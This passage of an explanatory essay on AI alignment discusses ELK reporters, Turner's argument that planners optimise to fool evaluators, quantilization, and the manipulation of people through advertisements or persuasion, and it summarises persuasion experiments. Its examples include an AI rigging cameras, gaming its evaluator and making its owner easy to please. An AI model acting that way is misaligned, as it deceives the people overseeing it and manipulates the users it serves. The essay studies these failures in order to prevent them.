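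Another possible clue is that a disconnected sensor might not stay disconnected. A commenter argued that a predictor should expect somebody to break into the simulation some day, after which the footage would become very strange. The simulated vault's future would then differ from the real vault's, and the predictor would have to track the difference. Christiano agreed but wasn't sure anyone could use this to recognise tampering, since almost any situation might lead to something strange eventually. The commenter also noted that a new AI guarding the equipment could make a break-in very unlikely.

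The owner could refuse every plan that creates an agent whose behaviour her predictor can't predict. This seems wise for guarding a vault, but it would severely restrict an AI that is supposed to run companies and compete with rivals for decades, because such an AI will often have good reasons to build or hire agents that know more than it does.

### Turner's case against searching for approval

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the mistake is to build an AI to find plans that an evaluator will approve. He imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. But as the boy who cares about her judgment gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates his plans more highly when they involve the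 teacher. He starts working less and spending more time at the gym. Once he is clever enough, he looks for any argument that would make her give him the highest possible mark.

According to Turner, this happens even with simple goals. An evaluator that only has to judge whether an AI has planted some flowers will also fail if a superintelligent planner searches for whatever raises its score. He concludes that the problem comes from the design, not from vagueness in the goal. He counts an AI that searches for plans for which an honest ELK reporter will say the diamond is in the room as an example of this design. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

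He accepts that safe evaluators exist in principle. For clear questions about what the predictor knows, a true direct translator would be one, so he and ARC disagree mainly about whether anyone can build it and be sure that they have. Safety would also require limiting the search to clear questions that the predictor has worked out, so the border cases and the smarter AI could still lead to failures.

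Turner's alternative is an AI that cares about diamonds and uses its own evaluations only as a guide. Such an AI can still make mistakes, just as a boy who sincerely wants to work harder might read about neurosurgery and ask a friend to operate on his brain. But the boy isn't looking for ways to fool himself, so he should run into far fewer of them than a planner that searches for them. One commenter added that a sensible agent would also consider how it generates plans. It could then foresee that searching every possible plan would turn up one that fools it, and use another method.

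Christiano and colleagues considered not building AI systems that pick plans because the predicted results look good, even when nobody understands the plans. They worried that such systems might be very effective, in which case somebody would probably build them despite the danger. That is a reason to prepare for such systems, but not a reason for the diamond's owner to choose one if she has a safer option.

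The owner would still need honest answers under Turner's proposal. She would want to know whether training had produced an AI that cares about diamonds, and whether a particular plan contains an honest mistake. She could ask a reporter clear questions about the vault and the plan, and the answers would be more trustworthy because the planner isn't trying to win the reporter's approval. His argument is therefore stronger against using clear answers as a target for the search than against using them as a check.

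### Choosing at random from the best plans

Another response is to keep the evaluator and weaken the search. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization*, which MIRI announced in 2015. The method starts with a distribution γ over plans, such as the plans a person might carry out, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected score and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

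A plan in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, and every other plan gets zero probability. So if plans can do hidden harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would have been under γ. Drawing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much expected harm as following γ, and drawing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense.

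If one plan in a million under γ secretly rigs the cameras, a random draw from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan, even if the reporter has never detected that kind of tampering. The owner can rely on this limit without knowing what the trick is, as long as she knows that people hardly ever do such things.

But the same limit applies to good plans. If one plan in 100 million works, a draw from the top 1% has at most a one in a million chance of finding a working plan. For an even chance of success, q would have to be at most one in 50 million. The upper limit on the probability of camera-rigging is then 50 million times one in a million, or 50, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilization therefore doesn't help in the bottom row of the table.

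Drawing from the top plans in γ works better if γ already contains plenty of good ones. Suppose skilled guards would choose a sound plan one time in ten and rig the cameras one time in a million. Drawing from the top tenth of their plans could then yield a sound plan almost every time, with at most a one in 100,000 chance of rigged cameras. The owner gets a plan as good as a very good guard's best work, but not a defence that no guard would have thought of, which may be what she wanted an AI for.

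Turner asks where a suitable distribution would come from, and whether any cut-off would leave mostly real diamonds. MIRI acknowledges that much depends on γ, and that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games, where increases in probability can multiply. If a disaster takes ten unusual choices in a row, and each becomes ten times as likely, the disaster can become ten billion times as likely. A daily chain of delegates, or an AI that replans every hour, would need a limit on the whole sequence of choices.

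MIRI suggests a partial answer to the problem of the smarter AI. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a ruthless optimizer to get it, but a quantilizer will tend not to if people rarely build one under γ. This protection will weaken as it becomes normal for people to hand tasks to powerful AI systems.

The owner can also combine quantilization with a reporter. She draws plans from what careful people might do and accepts a plan only if the reporter's answer is a clear yes. The chance that an accepted plan is bad is still e/(e + g), but drawing from human plans makes e smaller and g larger than drawing from arbitrary sequences of actions would. For tasks that people could nearly manage alone, this combination may be enough even if the reporter has faults.

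### Searches inside the model

Limiting the planner's search does little good if the model does its own searching. Suppose the owner lets her planner propose only 100 plans, but each comes from a network that has already compared a million alternatives internally. If the network favours plans that the reporter will approve, the 100 plans have already been through a strong search that she can't see. Christiano and colleagues use brute-force search only for simplicity. They expect that a realistic system would also learn which plans are worth considering, and say that people would then want honest answers from each learned part.

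Nate Soares of MIRI thought elicitation might fail at this point. An AI's most important abilities might come from something other than gradient descent, much as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes. The AI's concepts might then quickly become something a reporter can't interpret, so that honest answers stop just as the AI becomes dangerous.

Christiano replied that he often considers such cases. A network might search internally for good policies. Patterns of thought inside it might compete until the ones that gain the most influence take over. It might also reason about how to think better, or invent new algorithms with dangers of their own. He regarded several as real problems but didn't see why any would be fatal to ARC's approach.

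Christiano thought that making a network's internal search safe would resemble making ordinary training safe, with two further difficulties. Researchers can't adjust the inner search directly, so the outer training has to reward the network for making its own search safe. They would also have to show that a safe search is nearly as easy to learn as an unsafe one. Christiano tentatively thought that a successful solution to ontology mismatch would solve the first problem. He said the second was hard to discuss until somebody had a more definite method.

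He also questioned Soares's picture of a reporter that suddenly has to decode an alien mind. ARC wants to train the reporter alongside the model. At each small training step, the task is to start with a reporter that was honest before the step and find one that is honest after it. That is a much smaller job than interpreting a finished superintelligence, but it doesn't cover knowledge the model gains in some other way between training steps. Christiano said the reporter would need to keep up with those changes too.

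Christiano asked for a concrete example of a way of thinking that would defeat the reporter, and said Soares had not given one. Another participant objected that working only on failures one can already describe misses cases where the hard part is describing the failure. This objection has some force for someone deciding how far to trust a reporter, because a strong search can find a weakness before any researcher has described it.

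## Manipulation that no clear question reveals

A strong search can find weaknesses in a person as well as in a reporter. Someone who wants to change the owner's mind can compare many things to show her and pick the one that will work. If it works through some fact about her brain that nobody understands, she can question an honest AI afterwards and still hear nothing that worries her.

Christiano and colleagues concede that when the owner attributes something to chance, she can't learn from honest answers whether it is noise or part of a clever plan. For example, she might never find out that a virus with almost no short-term symptoms is slowly changing what she cares about.

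### The ten-second advertisement

In the main example, the owner watches a ten-second advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chose it with great care. Five years later, the owner decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them.

Suppose that on the evening after the advertisement she asks her usual questions and is truthfully told that she has eaten, nobody has hurt her, and the cameras are working normally. These answers could stay true every day for five years. She has no detailed theory of how advertisements affect people, so the AI has no usual explanation to contradict. If the AI judges plans by what she concludes after long reflection, as in the delegation scheme, it will decide that a future full of paperclips is excellent and help to bring it about.

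She could ask whether the advertisement manipulated her, but that question may have no clear answer. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making, unlike coercion. It includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, and leaves open the debates over how to define these terms. A sound argument and a manipulative advertisement can both change her mind through her own thinking, so people who knew the full story might still disagree about which she had seen.

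Christiano and his co-authors therefore try to do without reports of manipulation. They don't even want to ask whether the owner's neurons contain tiny machines that could influence her but are currently doing very little.

### Averaging over the people she might have been

Their remedy relies on subtle manipulation being rare by default, because it happens only when somebody chooses actions very carefully. Before the owner turns on the screen, she might see any of many advertisements. She doesn't know how any of them would affect her values, so they all look about equally good. Almost every version of her who watches a different advertisement will still think, five years later, that a future devoted to paperclips is pretty bad.

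Suppose there are 1,000 versions, and each rates the paperclip future from −1 (terrible) to +1 (excellent). The version who saw the marketer's advertisement gives it +1, and the other 999 give it −1. An AI that asks only the manipulated version gets a score of +1. An AI that averages over all of them gets

(1 − 999) / 1,000 = −0.998.

The AI now has a reason to keep her away from the advertisement, even if nobody knows how the advertisement works or that it is manipulative. The AI only has to predict what each version of her would say about paperclips, which can be clear even when her reasons are not. This remedy replaces an unclear question with clearer ones, as the questions about the chair and the strawberry did.

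The limits on the scores are important because, without them, a single convert could rate paperclips at +2,000 and bring the average to about +1.

More seriously, averaging also gives little weight to rare discoveries. Suppose one of the 1,000 advertisements is an appeal about a kind of animal suffering that nobody had noticed, and the version who sees it rightly decides that people should stop causing it. If the other 999 disagree, the average is again −0.998. Showing them the appeal might persuade them, but a good enough paperclip advertisement would persuade them too.

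### When most versions have changed

If the marketer can manipulate *m* of the 1,000 versions, the average is 2*m*/1,000 − 1, which is zero when he manipulates half of them and +0.8 when he manipulates 900. He might do this by buying every advertising slot, so that whatever she watches promotes paperclips. He might also have manipulated her last year. Every version starts from the woman she is today, so if her values have already changed, they all have the changed values.

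A weak influence on every version also goes undetected. If something raises each version's score by 0.3, the average rises by 0.3 and no version stands out.

To deal with attackers, Christiano and colleagues would widen the set of possible worlds to include what the attacker might have done differently. The average would then include versions who live in worlds where the marketer bought other advertisements. But this requires deciding how much each world counts. Suppose the marketer has found the best advertisement and is 99% certain to run it. If the AI weights worlds by how likely they are, the average is 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98, and the manipulation succeeds. To prevent this, the AI has to give substantial weight to advertisements he could have bought, even if he almost certainly wouldn't have.

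Counting every possible advertisement equally doesn't give a definite answer either, because the result depends on what counts as one advertisement. If the marketer has 9,001 slightly different edits of his best advertisement and there are 999 others, equal counting gives about +0.8.

He could also exploit the condition that the versions must look equally good beforehand. Suppose his advertisement comes with a voucher for a free lunch. The version who sees the advertisement then looks slightly better off than the rest, so if the AI averages only over exact ties, it averages over her alone. The comparison therefore has to include versions who look nearly as good, and someone has to decide how large a difference to allow.

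Christiano and colleagues themselves raise a different problem, one with no attacker. Suppose people are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. A small change causes no immediate trouble but slowly deranges them. This happens so gradually that an outside observer never notices. By the time people are deranged, their lives are too unfamiliar to her for the signs to be obvious.

The AI considers 1,000 mixtures of gases, all of which look fine to the owner, but people stay sane in only ten of them. The sane versions rate the paperclip future at −1. If the deranged versions all rate it at +1, the average is +0.98. If their scores are spread evenly between −1 and +1, they cancel out and the average is −0.01, so the sane versions' rating barely shows. The normal atmosphere is an exception among the possible ones, as the marketer's advertisement was, and averaging discounts both in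 the same way.

The proposed fix presumes that the average is right but lets certain arguments override it. One such argument is that a situation is closest to the conditions in which people have always lived. This lets the AI prefer familiar air without understanding why the wrong air drives people mad. Christiano and his co-authors avoid the simpler rule of trusting whatever would have happened if nobody had asked, because attackers may already have influenced that outcome.

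This rule handles both examples. Normal air is exempt from the average, but the woman who saw the marketer's advertisement is not, because her surroundings are no more traditional than those of her 999 counterparts. The rule is harder to apply to a whole way of life. A town with schools, antibiotics and video calls resembles the past in some ways but not others, and people may disagree about which ways matter. An attacker could also disguise his message as something traditional, such as a bedtime story.

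When no attacker is involved, Christiano and colleagues expect fairly simple reasoning and a slow, cautious path to work well enough. They see the risk that new conditions will derange people as a general problem of fast technological change, which would exist even if every AI did what its user wanted.

### Separating the judge from the world

The owner's own AI might also manipulate her. It is supposed to gain flexible influence for her, and it judges its plans by how happy future people will be with the result. But making people delighted with whatever they get may be much easier than making money in a competitive economy.

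Suppose an honest plan earns the owner £10 million, and her future self rates the result 7 out of 10. Another plan earns £1 million and leaves her so easily pleased that she rates it 9. An AI that relies on these ratings will choose the second plan.

The remedy is to have people in one possible future judge a different one. They would ask the AI what would happen there, just as the owner now asks about the predicted results of a plan for the vault. In this example, people from another future, who haven't become easy to please, might give the honest plan a 7 and the manipulative one a 2.

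The reason this works is easiest to see in symbols. Let *w*(*a*) be the world that plan *a* brings about, *h*(*a*) the people living in it, and V(*h*, *w*) the rating that people *h* give to world *w*. If people rate their own world, the AI looks for the plan with the highest

V(*h*(*a*), *w*(*a*)),

which it can raise by improving the world or by changing the people. If a separate group *h*₀ does the rating, the AI looks for the highest

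V(*h*₀, *w*(*a*)).

The plan no longer affects who the judges are, so making people easy to please gains nothing unless the judges approve of it. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a special case of "decoupled RL", a 2018 proposal by Tom Everitt. (RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a system by rewarding it for what it does.)

They mention that the judges' preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world they are judging. For example, a version of the owner who never married might see little value in a future in which she gives up a fortune to stay with her husband. The married version would think the sacrifice obviously worthwhile, and nobody would have manipulated her into thinking so.

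The AI's plan must also be unable to influence the judges. If they come from futures that the same AI would run in the same way, it could make all of them easy to please. A plan that hasn't started can't have changed today's owner, but she knows too little to judge distant futures, which is why the scheme exists. Separating the judges from the plan doesn't help if the marketer has already influenced them, so the AI would still need to choose judges from a wide range of possible people.

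### What the AI has to foresee

Like the delegation scheme, both remedies need answers to conditional questions, which may take a step beyond elicitation. For these remedies, the AI has to imagine that the agent trying to outwit it had chosen differently.

The AI must also be able to predict roughly as far ahead as the attacker. The marketer can compare a million advertisements and predict which one will make the owner love paperclips. If the owner's AI can do the same, it can predict that this advertisement will have an unusual effect. Otherwise, it will predict that all 1,000 versions of her dislike paperclips, and let her watch the advertisement.

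An AI without this foresight could make things worse. Five years later, it observes that she loves paperclips after all. It doesn't know that the advertisement caused this, so it may conclude that people generally come to love paperclips once they have thought long enough. It would then raise its prediction for all the other versions, moving the average towards +1.

Christiano and his co-authors think the most likely case may lie between these two. In it, the AI knows that somebody is trying to influence the owner and can guess that he will succeed, but can't work out which messages he considered. They hope the same rough reasoning would also let the AI guess what the owner would have thought without him, which they find plausible but far from certain.

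Even if the AI predicts everything correctly, it will eventually have to disappoint someone. The woman who saw the advertisement sincerely wants paperclips, and an AI that goes by the average won't give her a future full of them. She may decide that it no longer works for her and try to switch it off. The AI would then have to choose between her wishes and those of the 999 other people she might have been.

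### Human safety problems

Wei Dai, who challenged Christiano over strategy stealing, thinks people are easier to lead astray than most safety research assumes. He starts from two familiar faults of machine learning. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail on pictures unlike those in its training data, and on pictures someone has altered slightly to fool it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of these faults, and calls the results "human safety problems".

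Some of these problems can arise without an attacker. An AI that sincerely wants to help could give people power so quickly that their moral judgment can't keep up. It could invent pleasures that part of a person's mind can't resist, like a much stronger version of social media. People might ask it for moral arguments and get ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive. By trying to find what people like most, it would in effect be searching for the inputs on which their values fail.

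This undermines the assumption that manipulation is rare by default. If the owner's helpful AI would discover the same irresistible pleasure in nearly every future, then nearly every version of her has tried it, and the average reflects its effect on them.

Dai also thinks that deliberate attackers have an advantage over defenders. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, because it is easy to check whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act on them. Training an AI to defend the target is much harder, because nobody has a good test for distinguishing manipulation from useful discussion. The target could cut herself off from everyone, but this would harm her moral development. People who are unsure what matters also have more to protect in such a contest than an AI with one simple goal.

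In discussing these ideas, one commenter put more trust in explicit reasoning, which already works far outside the conditions in which people evolved. Another trusted gut feeling as a check on reasoning, as when someone's theory of society requires mass killing but she instinctively feels it is wrong. Dai agreed that reasoning and instinct can check each other, but both can be wrong in the same direction, and one can overrule the other. Instincts also come from a narrow range of past experience. He cited Nazism and cults as cases in which people had already exploited these weaknesses in others without AI.

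*Decoupling deliberation from competition* proposes a defence in which AI systems compete for resources on people's behalf while the people decide in peace what they want. Critics doubted that anyone could keep deliberation and competition apart. If an AI does whatever its user intends, the user's intentions are an obvious target for its rivals. When Alice talks with Bob, she may also be unable to tell whether he is thinking honestly with her or passing on what his AI is trying to make her believe. Small groups whose members trust one another could go on deliberating, but they might be unable to convince anyone else of what they had learned.

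One reply in that discussion was that there is little empirical evidence that backsliding would be widespread and permanent. This is a fair point about history, since societies have recovered from some very bad ideas. But that history is weaker evidence about a future in which an attacker can test its messages on accurate models of its targets.

*Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the bigger danger may come after people have solved alignment "according to a narrow definition". They might still lack the philosophical competence to stop persuasive technology from damaging how they reflect. This would be a serious problem for the sufficiency argument, which relies on people's future selves to answer the hard questions. Those future selves could become steadily worse at answering them even if an AI answered every clear question honestly.

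### Persuasion experiments

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems change people's minds. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, described an experiment with about 9,000 participants in which more capable models tended to be more persuasive. Follow-up experiments have compared AI with people who are good at persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders. It analyses 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, from four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

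AI moved people's ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. It also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, though the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at about the length and speed of a debater. This reduced the factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

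In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

A control group works much like the average over possible versions. Nobody can observe what the same woman would have thought after a different conversation, but if researchers randomly assign people to conversations, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference between them reveals an influence even if no participant noticed it. The comparison doesn't show whether the influence was manipulation. In the policy experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade by giving information, and some people who changed their minds may have had good reason to.

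The participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with changes of mind as accurate ones. An honest reporter would help people identify the inaccurate claims, because "Is that claim true?" is often a clear question. But it would leave in place any accurate claims that somebody had selected to mislead.

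Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people from the policy experiments who replied, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations either.

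These results fall far short of an advertisement that changes someone's life in ten seconds. The conversations in the policy experiments typically lasted about 14 minutes, and most of their effect wore off within a year. The experiments also measured opinions about particular policies and small gifts to charity, not the values people use to judge a whole future. But unlike the marketer, nobody in the experiments had chosen the messages for their effects years later. So the results are evidence against the idea that current AI systems can easily make large and lasting changes in a single conversation, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who can predict people that far ahead.

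They also don't show what happens to people who talk to AI systems every day. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Nobody knows whether the effects add up, but if they did, and each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, twenty conversations would move someone by 38 points. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. If the same few systems influence nearly everyone in the same direction, researchers will have trouble finding a control group that those systems haven't influenced.
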